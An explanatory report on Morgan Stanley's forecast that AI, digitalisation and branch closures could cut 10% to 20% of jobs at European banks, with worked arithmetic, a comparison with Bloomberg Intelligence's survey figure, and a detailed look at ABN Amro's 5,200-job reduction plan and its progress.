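# European banks' AI cost-saving plans and Morgan Stanley's forecast of 200,000 job losses

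## What Morgan Stanley forecast in January 2026

Morgan Stanley, an American investment bank, forecast in a research note for investors that European banks could cut one job in ten by 2030, more than 200,000 in all, as they adopt artificial intelligence (AI), move more of their business online and close branches. Newspapers reported the forecast at the start of January 2026. In the months that followed, several large European banks announced job cuts, some of them citing AI.

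Morgan Stanley sent the note only to its clients. The Financial Times reported it first (Abdullahi, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Warns*), and other coverage relies on that one story. The Irish Times republished the Financial Times text as *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’*.

### The sum and its units

The analysts looked at 35 lenders that together employ about 2.12 million people. A tenth of that is 212,000, which most headlines rounded down to 200,000. Over five years, that comes to about 42,000 jobs a year, or 2% of the workforce. Bank staff probably leave voluntarily at a higher rate than that, even at banks with low turnover. At Lloyds Banking Group in Britain, fewer than 5% of employees leave each year, compared with a historical average of 15%, according to FStech's *Morgan Stanley says 200,000 European banking jobs 'under threat' from AI*. In principle, a bank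 could therefore cut 10% of its jobs by not replacing everyone who leaves, provided that enough of the leavers hold the jobs it wants to cut.

Banks count staff either by headcount, which is the number of people, or in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one unit equals one full-time job. A bank with 800 full-time and 400 half-time employees has a headcount of 1,200 but only 1,000 FTE. The Financial Times wrote of "staff" and "jobs" without specifying which measure the 2.12 million figure uses, so comparing the forecast with a bank's plan stated in FTE may mix the two measures.

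Whether the cuts are gross or net makes a bigger difference. A bank that removes 1,000 back-office posts and hires 300 software engineers has made a gross reduction of 1,000 and a net reduction of 700. A cut of "one in 10 jobs" most naturally means a net reduction, which would take the workforce from 2.12 million to about 1.91 million. But the newspaper story leaves this unclear, and if the figure is gross, the banks would end the decade with more staff than the headlines imply.

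The analysts expected most of the cuts in "central services", the parts of a bank that do not deal with customers. These include the back office, which processes payments and keeps records; the middle office, which checks and controls what dealers and lenders do; and the risk management and compliance departments. If the cuts fall mainly there, those departments will lose a larger share of their jobs than the bank as a whole. For example, if a bank has 10,000 employees, 4,000 of them in central services, and cuts 10% of its jobs entirely from central services, those departments lose 1,000 of their 4,000 posts, or a quarter.

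The forecast attributes the job losses to branch closures and to AI together with "further digitalisation", the wider shift from paper and counters to apps and automated processing. Because branch staff deal with customers, some of the 212,000 jobs must lie outside central services.

In the one sentence that the Financial Times quoted from the note, the analysts wrote that many banks "have quoted efficiency gains coming from AI and further digitalisation" of about 30%. This is the banks' own figure, which the analysts did not measure themselves, and it combines gains from AI with gains from digitalisation, which began decades earlier. An efficiency gain also does not necessarily cut jobs. If a new tool saves a team of ten 30% of its hours, it frees the working time of three people, but the team shrinks only if the bank then removes three posts and does not give those people other work.

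Jason Napier, head of European banks research at UBS, told the Financial Times that "banks aren't delivering improved efficiency yet". He noted that cost bases were large and the tools not yet fully in use, and he advised doubters to spend more time with them. His reservation was about timing, but many banks were already quoting a 30% gain. Conor Hillery, co-chief executive of JPMorgan Chase for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, warned that people might lose their grasp of the fundamentals in the rush towards AI. He said his bank was trying to ensure that junior staff still learned core tasks such as building cash flow models. A bank that shares this concern has a reason to keep some junior jobs that software could do.

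### Why investors press for cuts

Shareholders judge a bank largely by its return on equity, which is its yearly profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital. The 111 large euro area banks in the European Central Bank's *Supervisory Banking Statistics for significant institutions* (2025) made €144 billion after tax in the first nine months of 2025. That is a yearly rate of €193 billion on equity of €1,949 billion, a return of 9.88%.

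European banks' returns do "persistently lag behind their US rivals", as the Financial Times puts it, but the gap has shrunk. The ECB's figure for euro area banks in 2024 was 9.54%, while the FDIC, the American deposit insurer, put the average for US banks at 11.01% in the last quarter of that year. The gap is smaller among the biggest banks. The rating agency Fitch, whose figures appear in Investment Executive's *Euro banks’ outperform, for now*, found an average return of 11.9% in Europe and 12.8% in North America for the 2025 financial year. Three years earlier, the averages were 8.9% and 12.2%, so the gap narrowed from 3.3 percentage points to 0.9.

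Euro area bank shares also rose, by 54% in 2025 according to the ESM (2025), the euro area's rescue fund for governments. They still traded at a lower multiple of book value (what a bank's accounts show as belonging to shareholders) than American banks, at 1.2 times compared with 1.6.

Investors are pressing for savings even after a year like that, partly because of doubts that the gains will last. A study for the European Parliament, *How have European banks developed along different dimensions of international competitiveness?*, attributed the recent improvement in profitability and efficiency to temporary economic conditions. The old gap would return if income fell back but costs did not.

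Investors follow this through the cost-to-income ratio, a bank's operating costs divided by its income. A lower ratio means a more efficient bank. In the ECB's nine-month figures, the banks had costs of €255 billion and income of €473 billion, a ratio of 54%. The Financial Times singled out France and Germany as countries where the ratio remains high, and the ECB's data confirm this and show why. The first two columns below are yearly rates calculated from the ECB's totals.

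| Banks in | Costs per €100 of assets | Income per €100 of assets | Cost-to-income ratio | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | €1.21 | €1.83 | 65.98% | 6.82% |
| Germany | €1.05 | €1.81 | 58.39% | 6.92% |
| Italy | €1.49 | €3.21 | 46.47% | 14.12% |
| Spain | €1.37 | €3.16 | 43.25% | 14.70% |
| All euro area (ECB sample) | €1.22 | €2.27 | 53.98% | 9.88% |

French banks spend about as much as the average for their size, and German banks spend less. Their cost-to-income ratios are high because they earn little. The comparison is rough, since French and German banks hold large books of derivatives, which add to total assets without requiring proportionally more staff. But it suggests that "inefficient" describes these banks poorly. Job cuts would still lower their ratios, though at their present income, French banks would have to cut costs by 18% to reach the euro area average.

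Morgan Stanley's analysts saw AI as a new chance to lower banks' cost-to-income ratio, because earlier rounds of cost-cutting had lost momentum. Supervisors' figures mostly support them. The ECB (2025) found in its yearly review of the banks that the ratio fell from 57.0% in 2023 to 54.9% in 2024, then stayed roughly level while cost pressures intensified. In the first nine months of 2025, costs were 2.7% higher than a year earlier and income only 2.2% higher, though the sample of banks had changed slightly. The European Banking Authority, the EU's rule-setting agency for banks, then reported in *The European banking sector enters period of geopolitical uncertainty* that the ratio had risen to its highest level since March 2023. Fitch was more positive, crediting the big European banks with containing cost growth.

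Staff accounted for 61% of European banks' costs in the latest full year, up from 57% in 2018, according to a later Morgan Stanley note described in eFinancialCareers' *Morgan Stanley thinks European banks are full of old staff*. If the people who leave cost as much as the average employee, a 10% cut in staff saves about 6% of all costs. On the ECB's totals, that would lower the cost-to-income ratio from 54% to just under 51% and raise return on equity after tax by roughly 0.8 of a percentage point, to 10.7%. This is nearly as large as the whole gap that Fitch measured between the biggest European and North American banks. It explains why shareholders can welcome a forecast of job losses, but the estimate is generous. It leaves out severance pay and the price of the AI systems, and it assumes that competition does not force banks to pass the savings on to customers.

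Economists at BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, doubt that costs are the main cause of the difference. American companies raise more of their money on markets, and banks earn commissions for arranging this while tying up very little capital. Job cuts at European banks would not remove that advantage. An analysis in Cyprus Mail's *Euro area bank valuations reach levels unseen since financial crisis* (2026) likewise attributes the lower share valuations of euro area banks mainly to the state of the economy and much less to the banks themselves. Both explanations may well be right, but banks still face pressure to cut costs because their chief executives can't control the euro area's growth. Filippo Alloatti of the fund manager Federated Hermes told S&P Global in April 2026 that when bank bosses talk about AI, "the punchline is always about bringing down the cost base".

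### What is not public

Morgan Stanley has not published the list of 35 banks, the model behind the 10% figure, or the split of the 212,000 jobs between AI and branch closures.

Without the list, outsiders cannot be sure whether a given bank's cuts count towards the total. The Swiss bank UBS, for example, took over its failing rival Credit Suisse in 2023, and FStech reported that it planned to shrink from just over 105,000 staff in mid-2025 to 85,000 by the end of 2026. If UBS is among the 35 banks and the analysts counted those 20,000 jobs, almost a tenth of the forecast comes from a merger. If the analysts left them out, the cuts are not evidence for or against the forecast. Without the list, outsiders also cannot tell where the jobs are. Large European banks employ many people on other continents, so the 212,000 jobs may not all be in Europe, although Il Sole 24 Ore's *Morgan Stanley*,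 among others, said they were.

The Financial Times reported a 30% efficiency gain and a 10% staff cut without showing how one leads to the other, so readers cannot tell whether the analysts calculated the 10% or assumed a round number. The share of the 200,000 job losses due to AI alone is also unknown. It could be most of the total or a small part of it, so "200,000 jobs lost to AI" is a misreading of the forecast.

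Later reports of the forecast added errors. The Financial Times gave the horizon as five years, but FStech gave it as four, which would raise the yearly pace from 42,000 job losses to 53,000. Il Sole 24 Ore changed a cut of 10% to one of "up to" 10%. Techzine's *AI threatens 200,000 jobs at European banks by 2030* says banks reported a 30% improvement thanks to AI, whereas the banks had "quoted" 30% from AI and digitalisation. It also presents the remark about France and Germany as a finding of the European Banking Federation, an industry body that the Financial Times text does not mention. *彭博：未来3-5年全球银行业或裁20万人，后台岗位最危险* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, sets Morgan Stanley's number beside a Bloomberg forecast of up to 200,000 job losses within three to five years. Bloomberg's figure is for banks worldwide, so the two should not be added together or confused.

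The Financial Times story gives only two banks as examples of restructuring. ABN Amro of the Netherlands had announced in November 2025 that it would cut about a fifth of its full-time staff by 2028. Slawomir Krupa, chief executive of France's Société Générale, had said in March that "nothing is sacred" in his drive to lower costs. The story does not attribute either example to the analysts, and it quotes Krupa on costs in general, not on AI.

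The Financial Times text carries a 2025 copyright line, so the analysts had finished their work by the end of that year. They could have drawn on ABN Amro's plan, so it may not be independent evidence that they were right. Plans that banks announced from January 2026 onwards are better evidence, at least for the original 10%. Farr reports in *European banks could cut 20% of jobs on AI, Morgan Stanley says* that the analysts gave a wider range of 10% to 20% on 28 May 2026. Plans announced from that date onwards are better evidence for the wider range.

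## How a 30% efficiency gain becomes a 10% to 20% staff cut

A Morgan Stanley team led by Giulia Miotto widened the forecast on 28 May 2026. Bloomberg reported the note, and other outlets based their reports on its story. The analysts thought AI could raise productivity in banking operations by about 30%, and that European banks could employ 10% to 20% fewer people within five years, according to a summary in Outlook Business, an Indian news site. They put the savings at 4% to 9% of costs.

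The analysts expected most departures to be voluntary. More than a quarter of the banks' staff are over 50, and the analysts' note, quoted by eFinancialCareers, called their retirement an "execution-free cost opportunity". Spread evenly, a cut of 10% to 20% over five years removes 2% to 4% of jobs a year. At Lloyds, where fewer than 5% of employees leave each year, a 4% annual cut would mean leaving nearly every vacancy unfilled. Banks with such low turnover would probably have to pay people to leave to reach the top of the range.

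### Why "doubled" is misleading

Many headlines said that Morgan Stanley had doubled its forecast. The Next Web's *Morgan Stanley doubles its forecast* and TechRadar's *20% of European Bank jobs at risk due to AI replacement* both put the new total at 400,000 jobs. Norman (2026), in *From mild to wild*, a column for the London newspaper City AM, also described the forecast as doubling. They compared January's single figure of 10% with the top of May's range, but 10% is still the bottom of that range. If the analysts counted the same 35 banks, the range is 212,000 to 424,000 jobs, and its midpoint of 318,000 is 50% higher than January's figure. The Next Web treats an outcome "somewhere between 10% and 20%" as the conservative reading, but that range is the forecast itself.

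The end date may have moved too, since the January forecast ran to 2030 and five years from May 2026 ends in 2031. TechRadar also wrote that workers "could be made redundant", which suggests dismissals, and that AI tools had already produced the 30% gain. Outlook Business summarized the 30% as a gain that AI could achieve.

According to The Next Web, the analysts raised their figure because more banks had committed to AI-led restructuring and productivity gains were arriving faster than expected. But two of its examples, ABN Amro's plan and Slawomir Krupa's remark about costs, can't explain a change after January, because both were already in an Irish Times story on 1 January.

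A range also fits better with what Morgan Stanley's analysts said in the spring. In *Europe's Banks Navigate Uncertainty*, a Morgan Stanley podcast with Miotto on 19 March, her colleague Alvaro Serrano called the effect of higher productivity on employment "the known-unknown". He was confident that banks would save money but much less sure what would happen to jobs.

### From productivity to jobs

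Press reports give the 30% efficiency gain and the 10% to 20% staff cut, but not the calculation that connects them. The arithmetic below is a reconstruction, not Morgan Stanley's.

A 30% efficiency gain can mean that each worker produces 30% more or that the same work takes 30% less labour. In the first case, a department whose workload stays the same needs 77% of its staff (1 ÷ 1.3), so it can cut 23%. In the second, it can cut 30%. The cut across the whole bank depends on how many of its employees work in departments where AI has this effect. To shrink the bank by 10% in the first case, those departments must employ 43% of all staff (10 ÷ 23).

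The result is sensitive to the size of the gain. Morgan Stanley's *How Banks Can Benefit From AI* (2026) estimated that AI would raise productivity by 20% to 50% over five to ten years in a wide range of functions. The table includes both ends of that estimate.

| Meaning of the gain | Staff no longer needed in affected departments | Share of all staff affected, for a 10% cut | Share of all staff affected, for a 20% cut |
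|---|---|---|---|
| Each worker produces 20% more | 17% | 60% | Impossible (120%) |
| Each worker produces 30% more | 23% | 43% | 87% |
| Each worker produces 50% more | 33% | 30% | 60% |
| The same work takes 30% less labour | 30% | 33% | 67% |

The low end of the forecast looks plausible on these figures. UniCredit, a large Italian bank, has said that half its staff work in the back office, according to eFinancialCareers. A 30% gain across that half would remove 11.5% to 15% of all its jobs. Fortune's *Wall Street job losses may top 200,000 as AI replaces roles* (2025) reports that Citi, an American bank, estimated in 2024 that 54% of banking jobs had a high potential for automation. A 30% gain in those jobs would cut the total by 12% to 16%. This is only a rough check, because Citi's category is not the same as jobs in which AI raises output by 30%.

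A 20% cut is much harder to reach because it requires a 30% gain among two thirds to nearly nine tenths of all employees. AI would have to save branch staff, advisers and dealers as much time as it saves payment clerks. Otherwise, banks would need a gain well above 30% in the back office, or would have to make the remaining cuts by closing branches.

The same percentages could also mean that AI makes everyone at the bank 30% more productive. The bank could then do its present work with 23% fewer people, so a 10% staff cut would turn 43% of the freed time into job cuts and leave the rest for other uses. Nobody outside Morgan Stanley can tell whether the analysts assumed a large effect on some employees or an effect on all employees, with only part of the freed time becoming job cuts. In the first case the losses would fall on a few departments, while in the second they could fall anywhere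 in the bank.

### What reduces the cut

These cuts assume that the amount of work stays the same. If it grows by 2% a year, a bank has 10% more to do after five years. Departments where each worker produces 30% more can then cut only 15% of their staff instead of 23%. To cut 10% of all staff, a bank would need two thirds of its workforce to be in those departments, and a 20% cut would be impossible even if AI helped every employee. If the work grew by 5.4% a year, the banks would need as many people after five years as they did at the start.

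Stock market analysts expect revenue at Europe's largest banks to rise by 9.4% over the two years to 2028, or about 4.6% a year, according to forecasts collected by S&P Global. Revenue is a poor measure of work, because it also rises when banks charge more or earn a wider margin on loans. But a bank that wins more customers has more payments to process and more accounts to check.

Redeployment and new jobs lower the figure further. Take a bank with 10,000 employees, half of them in departments where AI raises output per worker by 30%. The other assumptions here are invented for illustration:

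- With no growth in work, the bank needs 1,154 fewer people, a cut of 11.5%.
- If work in those departments grows by 2% a year for five years, the cut is 754 people, or 7.5%.
- If the bank moves 150 of those people into newly created jobs elsewhere, the cut is 604, or 6%.
- If it also hires 200 engineers and specialists to build and check its AI systems, the workforce falls by 404, or 4%.

The bank in this example could truthfully announce that AI had made more than 1,100 posts unnecessary, while its annual report showed a net fall of about 400 posts. The Next Web and TechRadar note that banks will need more data engineers and similar staff. The Next Web adds that European supervisors are pressing banks to strengthen their defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks, which also requires staff.

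American banks show that an efficiency gain can be slow to affect headcount. Bank of America employed about 213,000 people at the end of September 2025, four fewer than three months earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA’s Four-Employee Decline Suggests Bankers’ Jobs Safe So Far* (2025). JPMorgan Chase added more than 2,000 people in the same quarter, though both banks were predicting efficiencies from AI. In June 2026 Bank of America still aimed to keep its total headcount flat, according to 董's *全球大行正“达成共识*, which cites a Bloomberg story. *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) found that, across industries, the companies using AI most were generally also hiring more people. This does not show that AI creates jobs, because a growing company can afford both AI and more staff.

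There is also evidence on the other side. 金融界 reports that the six largest Wall Street banks cut more than 15,000 posts around the first quarter of 2026 while making record profits, and that they gave AI as the reason. It does not say whether that count is net of hiring. 董 also quotes Debasish Patnaik of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, as saying that banks were reducing their intake of junior analysts by up to two thirds. A largely voluntary reduction would begin this way, with banks hiring fewer people while the usual number leave.

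### From jobs to costs

The note's forecast savings look low relative to its job cuts. Staff account for 61% of costs, so cutting 10% of employees on average pay would save 6.1% of all costs, and cutting 20% would save 12.2%. The analysts expected savings of 4% to 9%. If the 4% saving corresponds to the 10% cut and the 9% saving to the 20% cut, each job cut would save only about two thirds to three quarters of the average cost of an employee.

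One possible reason for the gap is that the affected jobs pay less than average. TechRadar says the lowest-paid and entry-level jobs are most at risk, and back-office clerks generally earn less than dealers or managers. But the analysts expected older staff to leave, and long-serving employees tend to earn more than new ones in the same work. Lower pay therefore explains the gap only if pay differs more between departments than between age groups.

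Banks may also reinvest part of the savings. Spending about a third of them on software, computing and new technology staff would reduce a 6.1% saving to 4%. eFinancialCareers says the savings will pay for the extra technology spending, which suggests that the 4% to 9% is before reinvestment, although it does not say so outright. Pay rises could also reduce the saving if the analysts compared future costs with today's. The coverage does not show which of these explanations applies.

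If income stayed the same, saving 4% to 9% of costs would lower euro area banks' cost-to-income ratio from 54% to between 52% and 49%, based on ECB totals. Santander, Spain's largest bank, plans to lower its cost-to-income ratio by 9.3 percentage points to 36% by 2028, but S&P Global reports that AI accounts for only one of those points. At constant income, one point is about 2% of Santander's costs. UniCredit plans to use AI and other technology to cut costs by 1% a year through 2028. Five years of such cuts would save about 5%, near the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range, and not all of the savings would come from AI or from staff.

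### The other forecast of 200,000 jobs

On 9 January 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, published its own forecast of 200,000 job losses at banks worldwide (Bloomberg Law, *Wall Street Job Losses May Top 200,000 as AI Replaces Roles*, 2025). The figure is close to Morgan Stanley's total by coincidence. In June 2026, 金融界 presented the Bloomberg figure as a forecast for the next three to five years, although it was already 17 months old. People Matters' *HSBC joins AI-driven layoffs trend* (2026) also cited it, but said it came from the previous year.

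The figure comes from a survey of 93 chief information and technology officers. A speaker presenting the survey in a Dailymotion video said it was anonymous and the respondents worked for "many of the largest banks globally". Bloomberg Intelligence covers banks including Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs. On average, the officers expected a net workforce cut of 3%, according to Fortune, which republished Bloomberg's story. Nearly a quarter expected a cut of 5% to 10%. If that quarter averaged 7.5%, they account for more than half of the overall average, and the others averaged only about 1.6%.

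| | Bloomberg Intelligence, January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, January 2026 | Morgan Stanley, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Worldwide | 35 in Europe | European |
| Cut in staff | 3% on average, net | 10% | 10% to 20% |
| Jobs | Up to 200,000 | About 212,000 | 212,000 to 424,000, if the 35 banks are the same |
| Horizon | Three to five years | 2030 | Five years |
| Source of the figure | Survey of 93 technology chiefs | Analysts' estimate | Analysts' estimate |

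If 200,000 jobs are 3% of the total, the banks behind the Bloomberg figure employ about 6.7 million people, more than three times as many as the 35 banks in Morgan Stanley's forecast. A 3% cut at those 35 banks would remove only about 64,000 jobs. Both headline figures are 200,000, but Morgan Stanley's 10% to 20% cut is three to seven times as large a share of staff.

Neither method is clearly better. Technology chiefs know their own systems, and anonymity lets them be frank, but they rarely decide how many people a bank employs. They also answered before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 existed. Morgan Stanley's analysts had newer information, but they relied at least partly on efficiency gains that banks had quoted to investors. Banks have a reason to make those gains sound large.

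Much of the difference may come from how large a productivity gain each group expected. Eight in ten of Bloomberg's respondents thought that generative AI, the kind that produces text and computer code, would raise productivity and revenue by at least 5%. With a gain of exactly 5%, a bank could do the same work with 4.8% fewer people, so a net cut of 3% would mean that about 60% of the gain went to job losses. Morgan Stanley's range implies a share between 43% and 87% if the 30% gain applies to all staff. The respondents may have expected a gain much larger than 5%, which would mean they thought banks would use more of the freed time for other work. Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that AI could raise banks' pre-tax profits in 2027 by 12% to 17%, which is large compared with a 3% cut in staff.

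## ABN Amro: 5,200 jobs by 2028

ABN Amro is a large Dutch bank that the state rescued in 2008 and still partly owns. On 25 November 2025, five weeks before newspapers reported Morgan Stanley's forecast, ABN Amro (2025) announced that its workforce would shrink by 5,200 FTE, net of new hiring, between 2024 and 2028. The bank expected about half of the reduction to come through attrition, and more than 1,000 FTE had already gone in 2025.

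Marguerite Bérard, chief executive since April 2025, tied the cut to two targets for 2028: a cost-to-income ratio below 55% and a return on equity of at least 12%. The bank's cost-to-income ratio rose from 61.7% in 2024 to 64.4% in 2025, according to ABN Amro's annual accounts, and its return on equity fell from 10.1% to 8.7%. A ratio of 55% would only bring the bank close to the euro area average.

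The bank also needs higher income to reach that ratio. It expected costs of around €5.5 billion in 2028, according to Quartr's *ABN AMRO Bank (ABN) CMD 2025 summary* (2026), an automated digest of its presentations to investors that day. It also aimed for income of more than €10 billion. If income reached only €9 billion, the same costs would leave the ratio at 61%, about where it was in 2024.

Morgan Stanley commented on the plan the day it came out. It called ABN Amro's promise to pay out up to 100% of the capital the bank generates from 2026 to 2028 "the main positive today", according to *ABN Amro sets 2028 targets, plans full capital return and job cuts* (2025), a story on Investing.com. Morgan Stanley therefore knew about the 5,200 job cuts before its forecast became public, so the plan is weak evidence for the forecast, but it shows in detail what a cut of this size involves.

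### Why the press wrote both "a fifth" and "nearly a quarter"

ABN Amro's press release doesn't give the size of its workforce or the percentage being cut, and news outlets reported different figures. FStech's *ABN Amro unveils plans to axe nearly quarter of full-time staff* used a base of 22,000 employees. Brussels Signal's *Dutch bank ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs by 2028* (2025) put the cut at "about 24 per cent", excluding a further 3,670 contractors. DutchNews.nl's *ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs in latest banking sector shake-up* put it at "around a fifth" without giving a base. Jacob's *ABN Amro’s new CEO seeks to slash 5,200 jobs in major revamp*, for Bloomberg, put it at "almost 20%" of 27,500 employees, including staff from acquired companies.

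| Base | People | 5,200 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the end of 2024 | 22,000 | 23.6% |
| Employees and contractors at the end of 2024 | 25,670 | 20.3% |
| Bloomberg's base, including the acquired banks | 27,500 | 18.9% |

The first base counts only employees, but the 5,200 includes contractors, so the resulting percentage is too high. Contractors made up half of the 700 FTE that the bank cut in the third quarter of 2025, according to a transcript of its results call on Stock Alarm.

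The headcount used to calculate the percentage should also include staff at the acquired banks. ABN Amro completed its purchase of Hauck Aufhäuser Lampe (HAL), a German private bank, in July 2025, and agreed that November to buy NIBC, a Dutch mortgage and savings bank. According to Business Recorder's *Dutch bank ABN Amro to cut 5,200 jobs by 2028* (2025), Bérard told Reuters that the cuts would affect both banks. This makes 18.9% the most consistent of the three percentages.

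Bloomberg's base of 27,500 also fits the other published figures. *ABN AMRO To Cut Headcount In Cost Reduction Drive* (Burroughes, 2025) cites reports that ABN Amro will have around 22,300 full-time positions by 2028, which is exactly 27,500 minus 5,200. Subtracting ABN Amro's 2024 employees and contractors from 27,500 leaves about 1,800 people for HAL and NIBC. This is plausible, since ABN Amro's *Annual Report 2025* puts the combined staff of HAL and Bethmann, a German bank that ABN Amro already owned, at around 2,000. If the 27,500 left out contractors, HAL and NIBC would need 5,500 staff.

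Because of these acquisitions, the workforce will shrink by much less than 5,200. Including contractors, it was 25,670 in 2024, so a total of 22,300 in 2028 would be a fall of about 3,400, or 13%. Comparing the 22,300 positions in 2028 with the 22,000 employees in 2024, which excludes contractors, even gives a small increase. The bank's "net" figure accounts for hiring but not acquisitions.

The 18.9% figure is still the better one to compare with a sector-wide forecast, because the people at HAL and NIBC already worked for a bank. It is nearly twice the 10% in Morgan Stanley's first forecast, and ABN Amro has four years to reach it, compared with five in the forecast.

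The percentage of jobs affected is also unclear at ING, the largest Dutch bank, which planned to cut 950 jobs in the Netherlands. *Meer ontslagen verwacht bij banken*, an early 2026 report by the Dutch unemployment benefits agency UWV, says this is 6% of ING's Dutch jobs. DutchNews.nl reports that ING's Dutch arm has 12,800 staff, which would make it 7.4%.

### How much of the saving comes from AI

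ABN Amro lists AI as one of several sources of savings. It plans to have fewer legal entities, simplify and digitalise processes, phase out old computer systems and build AI into its technology. On the same day, it agreed to sell its personal loan business, Alfam, to its Dutch rival Rabobank, but presented the sale separately from the cost plan. If Alfam's employees move to Rabobank, ABN Amro's headcount will fall without the sector losing any jobs.

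The bank planned to save €900 million by 2028, which Quartr divides as follows:

- €400 million from more efficient operations
- €200 million from combining ABN Amro with the banks it has bought
- €200 million from "commercial optimization"
- €100 million from simpler IT

None of the four categories of savings is labelled AI. The €200 million from acquisitions comes from removing duplicate work, so at least a fifth of the savings probably has little to do with AI. AI savings are most likely to be in the €400 million from operations, but that figure presumably also includes savings from simpler processes and fewer legal entities. Even if AI produced all €400 million, that would be 44% of the total, though AI could also contribute to the IT and commercial savings.

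Staff cuts can account for only part of the €900 million. Dutch banks employ about 13,000 people to check customers and payments for money laundering, at a cost of €1.4 billion a year, according to industry figures reported by DutchNews.nl. That is about €108,000 per person. At that rate, cutting 5,200 jobs would save about €560 million, a little over three fifths of the planned total.

Bérard gave AI a more prominent role when she spoke about particular departments. She said that most of the jobs to go were in support functions and that AI could take over some of the work, according to DutchNews.nl's *Unions shocked by ABN Amro’s plan to slash 5,200 jobs* (2025). About 35% of staff in customer service, operations and money laundering checks were likely to go. UWV, drawing on a report in the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, applies the 35% only to staff who investigate transactions and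 money laundering, and says the bank would replace them through AI or by moving the work abroad. Jobs that move abroad are not lost to AI, and if the bank hands the work to an outside supplier, its headcount falls even though people still do the work.

Money laundering checks cannot explain most of the cut. UWV estimates that if every Dutch bank replaced 35% of the people who do them, about 4,500 jobs would go nationwide, fewer than the 5,200 that ABN Amro alone plans to cut.

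UWV concluded that AI played a part in the Dutch reorganisations but that the main cause was the wish to save money. ABN Amro's costs were high compared with those of other banks. Some of UWV's evidence is indirect because it concerns Dutch employers in general: many AI projects fail, few employers use AI much, and those announcing dismissals tend to blame wages, energy costs and uncertainty. UWV's evidence on money laundering checks is more specific. These checks are often complex and require contact with customers, and new AI systems create extra work at first because people have to install them, check their output and train the staff.

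ABN Amro's AI tool Delphi helps analysts assess risk in money laundering cases, but people still make the judgement, according to the bank's results for the third quarter of 2026. ABN Amro (2026) said the tool had improved efficiency and quality but did not say how many hours or jobs it had saved. The bank also extended its contract with the Indian IT company Infosys, partly to speed up its use of AI.

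### Unions and the social plan

The unions had expected job cuts, but not on this scale. Harma Pethke of De Unie said the news was "like a bomb going off". Arthur Bot of the union federation CNV said profit growth was behind the cuts, and complained that nobody knew whether they would be mainly in the Netherlands or abroad. Arne Gorter of FNV, another federation, found it incomprehensible that a bank earning billions would cut so many jobs when staff were already overworked and absenteeism was at a record high. If AI saves less time than the bank hopes, the remaining staff will have even more work.

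Press coverage of the announcement quotes the unions but not the works council, the elected body that represents employees inside a Dutch company. Retail Banker International reported that the sale of Alfam, which was part of the plan, needed the council's approval.

ABN Amro's social plan gives people who lose their jobs financial support and help finding other work. It began in January 2025 and was due to run for 18 months, according to De Unie's *ABN-AMRO*, a page of answers for members. On 12 November 2025, thirteen days before announcing the job cuts, ABN Amro (2025) confirmed that the plan would continue unchanged until July 2029, so it covers the whole period of the cuts.

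ABN Amro has to cut about 2,600 jobs by means other than attrition. Brussels Signal reported that the bank would rely mainly on voluntary redundancies but expected some compulsory ones. The bank set aside €400 million for restructuring through 2028 and excluded that amount from its financial targets. If all of it went to 2,600 people, they would receive about €154,000 each. The real average is probably lower, since some of the 2,600 are likely to be contractors and restructuring usually involves other costs.

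Attrition should be the easier half of the cuts. Spread over four years, 2,600 jobs come to 650 a year, or 2.4% of the 27,500 base. That is probably less than the bank's normal turnover, though some of the people who leave will hold jobs it wants to keep.

Dutch employers must notify UWV if they expect to dismiss at least 20 people within three months. In 2025, banks gave notice for more than 3,000 employees, compared with a few hundred in 2024. The total covers all banks, and UWV does not record how many of these dismissals went ahead, but the notices show that Dutch banks were not relying on attrition alone.

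### Progress up to the third quarter of 2026

The bank says it is on course. It reports progress without counting the staff who joined with HAL and NIBC.

| By the end of | FTE cut since 2024 | Share of the 5,200 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Almost 1,000 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 29% |
| September 2026 | About 2,400 | 46% |

The December figure comes from ABN Amro's results for the fourth quarter of 2025. UWV places a third of those 1,500 cuts in early 2026, but the bank's results are the better source. The last figure is calculated from the 46% the bank reported in November 2026.

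Seven of the plan's sixteen quarters (44%) had passed by then, so the cuts were almost exactly in line with a steady pace. The bank cut about 375 FTE a quarter in 2025 and about 300 a quarter in the first nine months of 2026. It must cut about 310 a quarter until the end of 2028 to reach the remaining 2,800, so it has no room for a further slowdown. The bank acknowledged that the pace had slowed in the third quarter of 2026.

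The early cuts fell largely on contractors. Their number had dropped by 1,100 in 2025 by the third-quarter results call, according to the transcript on Stock Alarm. That is at least as large as the total reduction up to then, which suggests the bank's own payroll had hardly shrunk. Contractors are cheaper and quicker to remove than employees, so the later part of the plan is likely to be harder. If Morgan Stanley's total of 2.12 million staff covers only employees, these first cuts do not count towards its forecast.

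The first savings show little sign of AI. The bank had saved €160 million by the end of 2025, mainly through commercial optimisation and simpler IT, according to Quartr's *ABN AMRO Bank (ABN) Investor presentation summary*. Operations, where AI would probably matter most, were not among the main sources of savings.

Costs fell faster than planned. In May 2026, ABN Amro (2026) lowered its forecast for the year's costs from €5.6 billion to around €5.5 billion, the level it had planned for 2028, and it kept that forecast in November. Savings now have to offset rising wages and a full year of costs from NIBC, which joined the group only on 1 August 2026.

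Wage rises will use up a good part of the planned savings. On 20 November 2026 the bank agreed with the unions CNV, De Unie and Our NEXT Move to raise wages by 3% in January 2027 and 3% in January 2028, according to Nieuws.nl's *ABN AMRO bereikt cao-resultaat na stakingen, maar niet met FNV* (2026). If staff account for 61% of ABN Amro's costs, the average for European banks, the two rises together will cost €200 million a year, more than a fifth of the planned €900 million.

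The agreement still needed the approval of the unions' members, and FNV rejected it. FNV had called three strikes that autumn over the pay offer and compulsory office days, not over the job cuts, according to Nieuws.nl's *FNV-acties bij ABN AMRO na vastgelopen cao-overleg* (2026). The agreement requires at least two days a week in the office, whereas the bank had previously only recommended one. The stricter rule may lead more people to resign, which would help the bank reach its attrition target.

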